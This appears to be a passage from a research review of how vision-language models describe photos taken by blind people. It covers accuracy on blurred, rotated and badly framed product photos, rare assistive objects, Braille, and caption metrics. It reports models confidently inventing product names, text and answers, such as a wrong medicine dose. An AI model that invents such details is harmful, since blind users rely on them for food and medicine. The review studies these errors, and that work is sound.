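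The team tested the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 72B. They chose GPT-4.1 because Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT all used OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation. Anyone can download Llama and Molmo, and the team ran compressed versions of both on their own computers.

The researchers marked all 7,436 captions from the four models by hand, without knowing which model had written a caption or which flaws the photo had. A caption had to get the product, brand and variety right. Spelling mistakes did not matter, but calling grilled chicken "fried chicken" counted as an error. In a trial on 200 captions, the four markers' agreement was 0.859 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

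| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
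| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Bad framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| All with several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

GPT-4.1 got 11 of the 729 clear photos wrong (1.5%), but one in four of the flawed photos. From clear to flawed photos, Gemini's accuracy fell by a similar amount, 24 points, while Llama's fell by 42 and Molmo's by 51. Llama and Molmo were about 12 points behind GPT-4.1 on clear photos and more than 30 points behind on flawed ones. Comparing models only on clear photos would therefore badly understate how much the choice of model matters to a blind user.

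Rotation alone had little effect on the accuracy of GPT-4.1 or Gemini, but Molmo identified only about a third of the rotated products. Gemini did better than GPT-4.1 on photos with both blur and rotation, but only by seven photos out of 75.

### What the models got wrong

One blurry photo showed a tin of Great Value light red kidney beans. GPT-4.1 identified it correctly, but Gemini described a tin of Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama a tin of Great Value tomato soup, and Molmo a tin of Honeysuckle Hill turkey chilli. All three wrong answers fit a white tin with something red on the label. These three models seem to have detected the colours and named a plausible product to match.

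Bad framing led to similar guesses. A photo of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero showed the word "Zero" but not the brand name. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three called it Pepsi Zero. Filling in missing text can also produce the right answer. GPT-4.1 and Gemini correctly named a bag of Tide Pods from parts of the two words. Llama recognised "Tide" but missed "Pods", and Molmo identified the product only as laundry detergent.

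A very small movement of the camera can change whether a model identifies a product, and a blind photographer has no easy way of knowing that half a letter of its name is out of frame. All four models failed on a blurry, sideways photo of Mucinex, a cough medicine, that cut off half of the "M". Three of the four named it correctly in a second photo, which was also blurry and just as sideways but showed the whole "M".

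On flawed photos, GPT-4.1 was no less accurate when the label was rounded, although respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues complained about rounded bottles and tins. It was right on 77.1% of the photos with rounded labels and 73.9% of those with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text. Large text panels, such as nutrition tables, lowered accuracy somewhat across the four models. They did less harm when the framing was bad, perhaps because the small print helped identify a product whose name was out of view.

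### Odds, percentage points and combined flaws

Garg and colleagues report that blur lowered GPT-4.1's odds of a correct answer by 94%, which corresponds to a fall in accuracy of about 19 percentage points. The first figure is much larger because odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, change very quickly when accuracy is close to 100%.

The figures come from a logistic regression that the researchers fitted for each model. It gives every photo a score, *z*, and turns the score into a probability of a correct answer:

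*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

In the regression for GPT-4.1, a photo without blur, bad framing or rotation scores 4.107. Blur lowers the score by 2.783 and bad framing lowers it by 2.497. When a photo has both, the score falls by 2.041 less than the sum of those two reductions.

| Photo | Score *z* | Right answers per wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three flaws | 4.107 | 61 | 98.4% |
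| Blur | 4.107 − 2.783 = 1.324 | 3.8 | 79.0% |
| Bad framing | 4.107 − 2.497 = 1.610 | 5.0 | 83.3% |
| Blur and bad framing | 4.107 − 2.783 − 2.497 + 2.041 = 0.868 | 2.4 | 70.4% |

When accuracy falls from 98.4% to 79.0%, a drop of 19.4 points, the odds of a right answer fall by 94%, from 61 right answers per wrong one to 3.8. The same fall in odds would lower accuracy by far more points for a model that started near the middle of the scale. A model that started at 50% accuracy would drop to about 6%.

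This makes odds a poor way to compare models. Llama lost 37 percentage points to blur, almost twice as many as GPT-4.1, even though its odds fell by less (84%, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1). Llama started lower, at 85.7% in its own regression, and blur took it down to 48.4%.

The regression also shows that two flaws together lower accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects. For GPT-4.1, blur alone lowers accuracy by about 19 points and bad framing alone by about 15, which add up to 34, but together they lower it by 28. GPT-4.1 scored 71.1% on photos with both flaws. Without the 2.041 that the regression adds back for these photos, the predicted accuracy would be 24%.

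The combined drop in accuracy is smaller than the sum of the two separate drops, mostly because a photo that either flaw would make the model get wrong counts as only one error. GPT-4.1 keeps about 80% of its correct answers when photos are blurred and about 85% when they are badly framed. If the two flaws acted independently, it would keep 68% when a photo had both, for an accuracy of 67%. The regression gives 70.4%, which leaves three or four points to explain. Some packages may be hard to identify under either flaw. Garg and colleagues suggest that further damage makes little difference once a photo is bad enough, but GPT-4.1 still identified most of the products in photos with both flaws, so its accuracy could have fallen much further.

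### Which photos the product test covers

People could make out every flawed photo in the test. At least four of the five original workers had captioned each one, and the researchers had identified the exact product it showed, sometimes by searching online. Missing information alone therefore can't explain GPT-4.1's errors on a quarter of these photos.

For the same reason, 75% is not an estimate of how often GPT-4.1 would be right in daily use. The test leaves out the photos that most annotators could not describe, on which any model would presumably do worse. It also leaves out photos with milder flaws, on which only two or three workers agreed and models would probably do better. It has no photos with several products, and it includes few brands from outside the United States. The researchers did not mark expiry dates or ingredients, which users often want to know.

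The test provides little evidence about light or obstruction. Only four photos were rated too dark by at least four workers, eight too bright and 14 obstructed, so the researchers left these flaws out of the regressions. The CLIP results are still the better evidence on these flaws, although CLIP is an older and quite different kind of model.

Garg and colleagues' instructions to the models may also have affected the results. They told the models not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly visible, which made the captions less likely to warn the user that the photo was poor. For a blurry photo of a Yoplait yoghurt, GPT-4.1's caption did say that it could not identify the brand, while Gemini's described a Godiva chocolate. Both captions counted as wrong, although a blind user would much rather have GPT-4.1's.

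### Newer models

Newer versions have replaced all four models, and tests from 2026 suggest that some of the newer versions handle at least some kinds of image damage well. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 167 of 170 clean diagrams exactly. With artificial blur, it transcribed 165 exactly at the weaker level and 167 at the stronger one. Image compression did more harm, reducing the number to 153 at one setting but only to 160 at a harsher one.

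Rotation still lowered models' average quality score by 19.4 points in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), which tested them on describing scientific charts. No other change to the whole image lowered it more. For comparison, GPT-5.2 scored 96.2 on undamaged bar charts. The paper also tested charts with selected parts blurred. The best models lost roughly 8 to 10 points when the blurred part could not be worked out from the rest of the chart, but only 1 to 3 points when it could. GPT-4.1 had shown the same pattern with the Tide Pods, which it could complete from the visible letters, and the Sprite, which it could not.

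None of these images came from blind photographers, and artificial damage is an imperfect substitute for real flaws. Researchers often use it because the standard collections have few natural examples. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) found too few naturally poor photos in its two collections, so it added blur, noise and compression in steps to clear photos that models recognised. In 2020, Chiu and colleagues ran five automatic quality-scoring methods on the VizWiz photos, and none could separate the recognisable photos from the unrecognisable ones. They suspected that this was partly because artificial distortions do not look like the results of poor focus, lighting and framing.

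When software blurs a clear photo, the label stays upright, well lit and fully in the frame, but 59% of the flawed photos in the product test had more than one flaw. Gemini 3.8 Flash's results on blurred diagrams are therefore encouraging, but they can't show how far above GPT-4.1's 2025 score of 75% a current model would score on the same photos.

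## Objects and words that training data rarely contain

A model can also fail on a sharp, upright, well-lit photo if its training data contained few pictures of the object or few captions that named it. Blind people own many things that rarely appear on the web. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) describes a Braille display as a rectangular device with a single line of Braille and six keys for typing. A liquid level indicator hangs over the rim of a cup and beeps when the drink is near the top.

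### What counts as a disability object

In their study of CLIP, Massiceti and colleagues defined disability objects as those that assist blind or low-vision people, and called the ones nobody else uses exclusive disability objects. Three annotators sorted the 486 objects in the ORBIT dataset and found 55 disability objects, 42 of them exclusive. The other 431 were everyday things such as keys and mugs.

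Dog leads, glasses, inhalers and insulin pens counted as disability objects but not exclusive ones, since many sighted people use them too. Some other decisions are harder to defend. Hearing aids, dictaphones and dog poo counted as exclusive, while "reading glasses" and an object labelled "p939411 white cane" ended up among the everyday objects. A few misplaced objects can't have moved the averages much.

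### CLIP's accuracy on disability objects

For each disability object, the researchers set up five pairs of tasks, each with 100 frames and 20 candidate names. In one task of each pair, CLIP had to pick out the disability object's name from among 19 everyday objects' names. In the other, the correct name was also that of an everyday object. The test covered 27,500 frames for each type of task.

| Object type | Clean videos | Clutter videos |
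|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| All disability objects | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Exclusive disability objects | 36.5% | 22.6% |

The gap between everyday and disability objects was 17.1 points in clean videos and 25.1 in cluttered ones. The paper's text gives the clean-video gap as 21.1 points, and 25.3 for exclusive objects, but those figures match the averages across clean and cluttered videos.

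Sighted people also use 13 of the 55 disability objects, such as dog leads and inhalers. Every disability object contributed the same number of frames, so the table also gives CLIP's accuracy on those 13. In clean videos, which show objects on a bare surface, it was (55 × 41.8 − 42 × 36.5) / 13, or about 59%, the same as for everyday objects. The whole gap between disability and everyday objects in clean videos therefore came from the 42 that only blind people use. In clutter, the same calculation gives 36% for the 13 shared objects, well below the accuracy on everyday objects.

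Clutter probably lowered accuracy more for disability objects because CLIP could choose another object in the photo. If a Braille notetaker lies next to a mug and "mug" is one of the 19 wrong answers, CLIP may give "mug" the highest score, which counts as an error even though the mug is there. This error is more common for objects that CLIP matches only weakly to their own names. Unusual combinations of objects may also lower accuracy. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that CLIP, and larger models built on it, were less accurate on pairs of things that rarely occur together in training data.

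Disability objects explain little of the 15-point gap between blind people's photos and web images. They make up 11% of ORBIT's objects, so a shortfall of 17 to 25 points on them lowers the ORBIT average by only 2 or 3 points, and VizWiz-Classification contains none. But talking-book players, Braille notetakers and liquid level indicators were among the objects CLIP recognised worst, which matters more than the average to someone trying to find one.

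Poor filming doesn't explain the shortfall either. Blur affected 30% of the clean frames of disability objects and 33% of those of other objects, while rotation affected 5% and 17% respectively. When Massiceti and colleagues controlled for these flaws in their regression, accuracy on exclusive disability objects was still 29 points lower.

Most image flaws lowered accuracy no more on disability objects than on everyday objects. An obstruction, for example, lowered it by about 9 points on everyday objects and 7 on exclusive disability objects. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that is already wrong most of the time has fewer right answers to lose. Bad light was the exception. It lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16, one of OpenAI's versions of CLIP, by 21 points on everyday objects and by a further 24 on exclusive disability objects, although only 205 frames of disability objects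 had this flaw.

### How often training captions name these objects

Massiceti and colleagues then searched the captions of three public training collections, LAION-400M (401 million captions), LAION-2B (2.3 billion) and DataComp-1B (1.4 billion). They used software to extract phrases that name a physical object, such as "green park bench". They grouped ORBIT's objects into kinds and listed two synonyms for each kind of everyday object. For each kind of disability object they listed at least four, because early counts for these objects were so low. They then counted the phrases that contained each synonym and divided each kind's total by its number of synonyms.

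By this measure, the captions in all three collections mentioned disability objects 16 to 17 times less often than everyday objects. The counts varied widely between individual kinds of object.

| Kind of object | Mentions in LAION-400M | Mentions in LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Mugs and cups | 10,360 | 39,145 |
| Keys | 8,770 | 31,370 |
| Glasses (as a disability object) | 17,620 | 68,169 |
| Dog leads | 434 | 1,663 |
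| Dictaphones | 40 | 185 |
| Guide canes | 21 | 79 |
| Braille displays and notetakers | 4 | 8 |
| Liquid level indicators | 1 | 5 |
| Talking-book players | 0 | 2 |

Glasses accounted for 96% of the mentions of disability objects in LAION-400M's captions. The synonyms counted for glasses included "glass", "frame" and "spec", so wine glasses and picture frames must have inflated the total. Without glasses, 706 mentions remain, and the captions mention everyday objects roughly 400 times as often per synonym as disability objects. The published ratio, which includes glasses, therefore greatly understates how rare canes and Braille devices are.

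String matching also misses objects that captions leave out or name differently. A photo of a blind man with a cane may have the caption "man crossing the road", and the list did not include the word "cane" alone. Some matches are also false. The term "pen friend", a device that reads out audio labels, also matches captions about people who write letters to each other. The totals look too low to be counts of captions. "Car" and "vehicle" together have 22,867 mentions in LAION-400M, while "man" occurs 3.5 million times as a phrase of its own. The search may have counted each distinct phrase once, in which case the figures are only a rough guide to relative frequency.

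### Colour words and material words

Blind people often describe their belongings by how they feel to the touch, so an app may have to find "my leather wallet". Massiceti and colleagues had annotators give 208 ORBIT objects a colour and a material. They then had CLIP choose among 20 labels with colours, such as "yellow mug", and among 20 with materials, such as "plastic mug". Across the 25 versions of CLIP, accuracy averaged 7.1 percentage points lower with the material labels.

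Adding an object's material to its label sometimes made the label match the photo less well than the object's name alone. In clean videos, the average match, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 24.07 for the name alone, 25.20 for the name with the colour, and 23.88 for the name with the material.

Training captions mention colours about four times as often as materials, so rarity may explain the weaker results for materials. But a camera records colour directly, while a plastic mug and a ceramic one can look alike in a photo. Many household objects are also plastic, and adding "plastic" to several of the 20 labels does little to tell them apart. The test can't separate these explanations.

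### Detection and image generation in 2022

Massiceti and colleagues also tested ten disability objects and ten everyday objects on two 2022 systems that use CLIP. They chose the five of each type that CLIP recognised best and the five it recognised worst, so the results are illustrations, not estimates of typical performance. OWL-ViT, which draws a box around a named object, found six of the ten everyday objects in all nine test frames, but only three of the disability objects. DALL-E 2, an image generator, drew everyday objects correctly in 74 of 80 attempts and disability objects in 18 of 80. It drew a walking stick for "guide cane", and books or rivers for "Victor Reader Stream", a brand of talking-book player.

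### Vision-language models on the same objects

By 2025, vision-language models were still much worse at identifying assistive objects than other objects. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested seven open models on 1,036 ORBIT clips, some clean and some cluttered, of objects in 92 categories. The models had to name the object in free text. Another language model rated each answer on a three-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to percentages.

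| Model | General objects (880 clips) | Assistive objects (156 clips) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 69.8% | 39.7% | 30.1 |
| LLaVA-Video | 65.7% | 41.3% | 24.4 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 65.1% | 44.2% | 20.9 |
| InternVL2.5 | 59.1% | 36.5% | 22.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 56.0% | 26.0% | 30.0 |
| VideoChat-Flash | 56.0% | 20.8% | 35.2 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 52.2% | 25.3% | 26.9 |

The accuracy figures are not comparable with CLIP's, because naming an object freely is harder than choosing from 20 names. Part of the gap may come from how specific the right answer is. For example, one model called a liquid level indicator a "measuring cup", which is wrong but close. Still, every model had a gap of more than 20 points and, unlike CLIP, none had to match a photo to an owner's unusual label.

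The models also tended to answer questions when the video did not contain the answer. Karamolegkou and colleagues wrote questions about 98 ORBIT videos, including some about things the videos did not show. Accuracy on those questions was between 8% and 18%. When asked what was written on a parcel, one model replied "Amazon", although the writing was not clear in the video.

ORBIT covers things people own and keep at home. Street equipment may also be rare in training data, since *NavAble* (2026), a dataset for blind navigation, was created partly because existing collections lacked objects such as door buttons. It has 11 categories of these objects, but it provides training data and does not test the assistants that blind people use.

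### Whether rarity causes the failures

The best evidence that rarity matters comes from a much wider set of objects. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, estimated how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets appeared in the training data of CLIP and of image generators. For CLIP, they counted a training example only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. On average, accuracy rose by the same number of points each time the number of examples grew tenfold:

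accuracy = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(number of examples)

This formula offers an explanation for one of the more discouraging results on ORBIT. Massiceti and colleagues found that more training data and larger models raised CLIP's accuracy on both types of object, but the gap stayed roughly constant. If both types follow the same line, then

gap = *b* · log₁₀(examples of everyday objects / examples of disability objects)

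LAION-2B mentions both types of object, such as canes and mugs, about four times as often as LAION-400M. Collecting more of the same web pages therefore barely changes the ratio between them or the predicted gap.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether the pattern arose only because common concepts have more training images that closely resemble the test images. They removed the 50 million most similar images from a collection of 200 million, and the pattern remained. It also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. On a new test of 290 rare concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake, 40 versions of CLIP scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. This gap narrowed in stronger models, which did not happen with disability objects.

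These findings are correlations, and there are many exceptions to the averages. Guide canes and a Braille display were among the five disability objects that CLIP recognised best, although captions rarely mention them. A dictaphone was among the worst, although captions mention it more often than guide canes. The everyday objects that CLIP recognised worst included a clock and a shoulder bag, neither of which is rare. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) lists other properties that earlier work has linked to CLIP's errors, including how abstract a word is, whether it brings a picture to mind and how much the photos in a category resemble each other.

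Part of the problem is probably that names like "Victor Reader Stream" don't indicate what the object looks like. When Massiceti and colleagues gave CLIP descriptions written by GPT-4 instead of bare names, the gap in clean videos fell from 17.1 points to 6.9 with the better of two methods. Using a few example photos and no names reduced it to about 2 points. CLIP could therefore tell most of these objects apart by sight when they were alone in the frame, but it couldn't reliably link them to their names, as would be expected from a shortage of captioned photos. In clutter, the descriptions still left a gap of 15.2 points, so the weak link to names can't be the whole explanation there.

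Researchers could test directly whether rarity is the cause by training two copies of the same model that differ only in some added photos. One copy would get several thousand captioned photos of canes, Braille displays and talking-book players, and the other would get the same number of photos of mugs, keys and remote controls. The researchers would then test both copies on the same ORBIT frames. If rarity is the cause, the gap between assistive and everyday objects should shrink only in the first copy. If it shrinks in neither, the assistive objects are probably hard to recognise for some visual reason. Neither Massiceti and colleagues nor Udandarao and colleagues trained models in this way.

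### Photos of Braille

The most recent results come from research on reading Braille. Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, and Braille was among the things respondents said AI handled badly. The researchers then tested eight open models on computer-generated images of Braille sentences rather than photos. Seven scored below 10 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct text, while Qwen2-VL scored 73.8.

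*Learning to Read Braille* (Jangra, Gawane and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 259 real photos of Braille from the internet and books. Of these, 215 showed Grade 1 Braille, which mostly spells words letter by letter, and 44 showed Grade 2, which also uses contractions, such as the letter c on its own for "can". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol transcribed 54% of the Grade 1 photos and 11% of the Grade 2 photos without an error. None of the other six general-purpose models got more than 11% of the Grade 1 photos right. GPT-5.6 Sol produced "hello world" for eight unrelated photos.

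GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Grade 1 Braille rose from 11% to 63%, with no extra training, when it ran inside Codex, a tool that let it crop, enlarge and filter the photo. Much of the difficulty must have been in making out the dots, not just in knowing Braille, though Codex can also run code, so the tools may have done more than make the dots easier to see. The same setup scored 0% on Grade 2. Claude Opus 5.5 with similar tools reached 88% on Grade 1 and 41% on Grade 2, but took about three minutes per photo.

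Jangra and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 11B separately on two sets of artificial Braille images. After training on 99,000 images from the earlier work by Karamolegkou and colleagues, it transcribed one of the 259 photos correctly. After training by the same method on about 277,000 new images, with dot sizes and spacing based on measurements of real photos, it transcribed 72% to 76% correctly, depending on a training setting. The photos and the model's design were the same each time, so neither can explain the low score after the first training.

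The two training sets differed in more than size. Both contained a great deal of Braille, but the Braille in the first set did not look enough like photographed Braille. When the researchers trained a smaller model on 500,000 images with longer texts, its accuracy was 73%, compared with 83% after training on the 277,000. This suggests that adding catalogue pictures of a rare object, such as a Braille display, to the training data might do little for photos of it taken at a kitchen table.

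### Other languages and other countries

Training data are also scarce for blind people who don't speak English. Karamolegkou and colleagues translated 500 VizWiz questions into 34 languages. Qwen2-VL's accuracy was 61.9% on the original English questions and 44.9% on the translated ones. PaliGemma's fell from 75.6% to 16.9%, partly because it often answered in English even when the question was in another language.

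Rarity doesn't explain this drop very well, because the models did about equally badly in languages with plentiful training text and in languages with little. They may have had little training in following instructions to answer in the user's language, except in English.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of rarity more directly in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). They trained models similar to CLIP on up to 100 billion image-text pairs. In one experiment they raised seven under-represented languages, including Telugu and Swahili, to 1% of the data each, from shares between 0.001% and 0.267%. Results in those languages improved substantially, with little loss in the others. Because the researchers changed the frequency themselves, this is evidence that rarity causes worse results, although for languages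 and not for objects.

Collecting more data helped with some tasks more than others. With the same amount of computing, going from 10 billion to 100 billion different pairs of images and text made no significant difference on standard Western tests. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photos from around the world, one model's accuracy at identifying where a photo came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. The largest model's accuracy at naming the objects rose only from 51.4% to 52.6%. Wang and colleagues also found that filtering out low-quality pairs, a common step in preparing training data, removed a disproportionate share of material from non-Western cultures.

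Blind people may take a photo to learn the very detail that a caption leaves out. One VizWiz photo shows a 500-won South Korean coin with a red-crowned crane on it. A model tested by Karamolegkou and colleagues described "an elegant coin featuring a bird in flight", which omits the coin's value. The researchers tested nine models on 324 such photos, using reference captions that named the cultural details. Qwen2-VL and Idefics3 scored about as well as they did with ordinary captions, while PaliGemma, Molmo and LLaVA-v1.6 lost 20 to 26 points. However, when the researchers read 100 captions from each of the two best models, they found about a third were accurate but generic, like the one for the coin.

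## What makes a description correct and useful

A description has to be true, complete enough for the photographer's purpose, specific enough to tell the object apart from similar ones, and short enough to be worth listening to. "An elegant coin featuring a bird in flight" accurately describes the 500-won coin, but it doesn't help someone who wants to pay with it.

A caption for the blurry photo of a tin of Great Value light red kidney beans from the product test can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose one person photographs the tin to find out whether the beans can go into a chilli, and another to find out how much salt they contain.

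| Caption | True | Tells the cook which beans they are | Gives the salt content | Quick to hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A can of beans" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "A can of Great Value tomato soup" | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Great Value light red kidney beans" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every word on the label | Yes | Yes | Yes, if that side is in the photo | No |

The first caption would also fit baked beans, so the cook still can't use the tin. The second, Llama's answer, is nearly as specific as the third but false. The third tells the cook enough but is useless to the person avoiding salt. Unlike truth, which depends only on the photo, the other three properties depend on who is asking and why. Stangl and colleagues, cited in *CANVAS* (2026), a paper on describing art, found that the information people want varies with the situation and the image's source.

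These properties also pull against each other. Each added detail is one more thing that could be wrong, so it can only lower the probability that the whole caption is true:

*P*(can of kidney beans) ≤ *P*(can of beans) ≤ *P*(can)

A developer who measured only whether descriptions were true would therefore end up with a model that calls every can on the shelf just "a can," which would annoy users. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, the error respondents encountered most often in product captions was missing information, such as brand names and ingredients. This may be partly because a missing brand name is easier to notice than a wrong one.

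### Counting shared words

Garg and colleagues marked captions by hand for the right product, brand and variety, which took care of truth and specificity together. Most researchers can't afford that, so they let software compare each caption with reference captions that people have written. The simplest method counts shared words:

precision = shared words / words in the model's caption

recall = shared words / words in the reference caption

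Suppose a photo shows an unopened 330 ml can of Coke Zero, and the reference caption is "a can of Coke Zero on a table". One model writes "a can of Diet Coke on a table", which is false. Another writes "Coke Zero, 330 ml, unopened", which is true and more useful than the reference caption.

| Model's caption | Precision | Recall | Share of its word pairs found in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
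| "A can of Diet Coke on a table" | 7/8 = 88% | 7/8 = 88% | 4/7 = 57% |
| "Coke Zero, 330 ml, unopened" | 2/5 = 40% | 2/8 = 25% | 1/4 = 25% |

The false caption scores higher on every measure because it has the same ordinary words in the same order as the reference caption. The measures give the one word that matters to someone with diabetes or a strong preference no more weight than "table".

CIDEr, the metric from the 2020 captioning experiment, reduces this problem by giving rarer phrases more weight. In a simplified version, if "Coke", "Zero" and "Diet" each count *w* times as much as an ordinary word, the reference is worth 6 + 2*w*. The false caption shares 6 + *w* of that, and the true one shares 2*w*. The true caption gets the higher recall only if 2*w* is greater than 6 + *w*, so a word in the product's name has to count more than six times as much as "table". Having several reference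 captions per photo also helps, since one of them may use the model's wording.

Counting shared words therefore measures how similar a model's wording is to that of the reference captions. Garg and colleagues warn that a caption can get a reasonable score this way even when it contains a serious error or omits something critical.

### What the reference captions leave out

The VizWiz reference captions average about 13 words. One example from Gurari and colleagues mentions a hand, "a can of Ravioli", a counter and a glass. It doesn't name the brand, and about half of it describes the surroundings. A model's description that correctly added the brand would get no credit for it when scored against this caption, and would lose some precision.

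Gurari and colleagues told the workers who wrote the reference captions not to speculate about what people in a photo might be saying or thinking, or about what happened before or after, which keeps invented details out. But they also told workers to summarise text and leave out photo flaws, and for a blind photographer the text and the flaws can be the most useful parts of a description. A user who hears "the label is cut off on the left" knows how to take a better photo, but a reference caption that follows the instructions would leave this out.

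As a result, a model could match these captions perfectly and still leave about two-thirds of users' questions unanswered. The captions were especially unlikely to answer questions that called for a number. Exact matching found the number in the captions for 8% of those questions, and a qualitative check found it for 23%. The captions answered questions slightly more often for photos with text (35%) than for photos without it (30%), even though the workers were told not to copy the text.

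Scoring an answer against a reference is also unreliable when the reference is much shorter. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, used 600 VizWiz questions whose crowd answers averaged 1.7 words. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, averaged 73 words on the same questions. If the reference answer is "Coke Zero" and a 73-word reply contains each of those words once, its precision is 2/73, or under 3%, however good the reply is. To avoid this, the researchers used a classifier to pick out the sentences that answer the question, so that the software can score only those.

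### Scoring captions with CLIP

Some metrics don't need reference captions. The best known, CLIPScore, uses CLIP to measure how closely a caption matches the photo. This avoids penalizing captions for being worded differently from a reference, but CLIP's weaknesses on blind people's photos affect the scores.

Metrics built on CLIP are most clearly unreliable for rare objects. In nearly two-thirds of the clean ORBIT frames that showed objects only blind people use, CLIP gave at least one false name a higher score than the true one. A caption metric built on CLIP would have the same error and give a model a lower score for correctly naming a Braille notetaker.

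True details can also lower the score, as words for materials did on ORBIT. "My leather wallet" would tend to score below "my wallet", even though the owner recognizes it by the leather. The score could also hardly distinguish the right expiry date from a wrong one, because CLIP works on a much smaller copy of the photo, in which the date would often be too small to read.

CLIPScore also doesn't account for why someone wants the description. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), blind and sighted participants rated descriptions on five-point scales, and the context in which an image appeared strongly affected what both groups considered a good description. Adding that context to CLIPScore brought it somewhat closer to what blind participants needed. A photo taken in a kitchen has no article around it, but the user's question provides similar context, which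 plain CLIPScore also leaves out.

Retraining CLIP has not solved the problem of irrelevant detail. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) describes retraining CLIP to favour texts that can replace an image over texts that only accompany it. The researchers compared the new scores with ratings from blind people and from sighted people, some of whom could see the image. Among other things, the raters judged whether a text avoided details that were irrelevant to the Wikipedia paragraph before the image. The retrained model's scores did not match those judgements significantly better than the original model's did.

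### Whose judgement counts

People can judge answers instead, but sighted people are an imperfect substitute for blind ones. Huh and colleagues had both groups rate long answers with and without the image, giving blind raters a description of the photo in its place. Blind raters judged unnecessary details less relevant than sighted raters did. They also found wrong answers more plausible, so their ratings are a better guide to whether an answer is useful than to whether it is correct.

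Blind people do not necessarily prefer descriptions from a more powerful model. In *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025), participants did not consistently prefer those from OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the researchers considered the model a strong candidate for improving descriptions. According to *CANVAS*, automatic metrics only weakly captured these participants' preferences.

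Fiers (2026) notes in *When Is AI Good Enough for Digital Accessibility?* that web accessibility experts also disagree about what belongs in alt text, and that there is no agreed method for judging it. Some organisations now give it 0 to 2 points in each of several categories. In Fiers's example, alt text gets 0 points in one category if key information is missing and 1 if it summarises the information but omits details. Unlike a single score, separate scores would at least show whether a caption failed because it was false, vague, incomplete or long-winded.

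### One sentence, then questions

A two-week diary study shows how much a description's accuracy can differ from its usefulness in daily life. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app called VisionPal in late 2024. It ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to describe each photo in one sentence, leaving out what might be obvious to a blind person and including what would probably be useful. Participants could then ask questions in a chat. The participants, who all already used such apps, made 551 diary entries.

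The researchers found no false details in 91.8% of the first descriptions, one in 7.5%, and two or more in 0.7%. But participants still asked follow-up questions in 68% of entries, often because the description had left out the detail they wanted. For example, they asked how much sugar was in a serving, whether a sausage was cooked, and whether a shirt was clean.

The answers were much less reliable than the descriptions. The researchers judged that 549 of the 626 questions could be answered from the photo. The app answered 56.6% of those correctly and another 6.4% correctly but incompletely. It gave false information in 22.2% of cases and declined to answer in 10.8%. The rest were technical failures or replies that did not address the question. The app did best on questions about visible features such as colour, with 77.1% correct. It did worst on text, which participants asked about most.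 Only 64 of 156 answers about text were fully or partly correct without errors, and 54 contained an error, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 200 mg instead of the 100 mg on the label.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for answers that seem helpful, and they cite research in which models became less reliable as conversations grew longer. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the model could leave hard details out of its one-sentence description, but users could then ask about them. It could describe a frozen meal accurately without reading the cooking time, but it had to read the cooking time to answer a question about it. The 91.8% and the 56.6% may therefore reflect the same ability applied to easy details and hard ones.

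The choice of scale also affects the study's comparison with an earlier diary study by the same research group, which tested a Microsoft captioning model. Only 32% of the 316 descriptions in the earlier study got the top score of 3, which meant that the description matched how a person would describe the scene. In the new study, a 3 meant only that the description contained nothing false, so "a can of beans" would get a 3. The newer model is surely better, and average satisfaction rose from 2.76 to 4.13 out of 5, but comparing the accuracy scores doesn't show how much it improved.

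### Long descriptions

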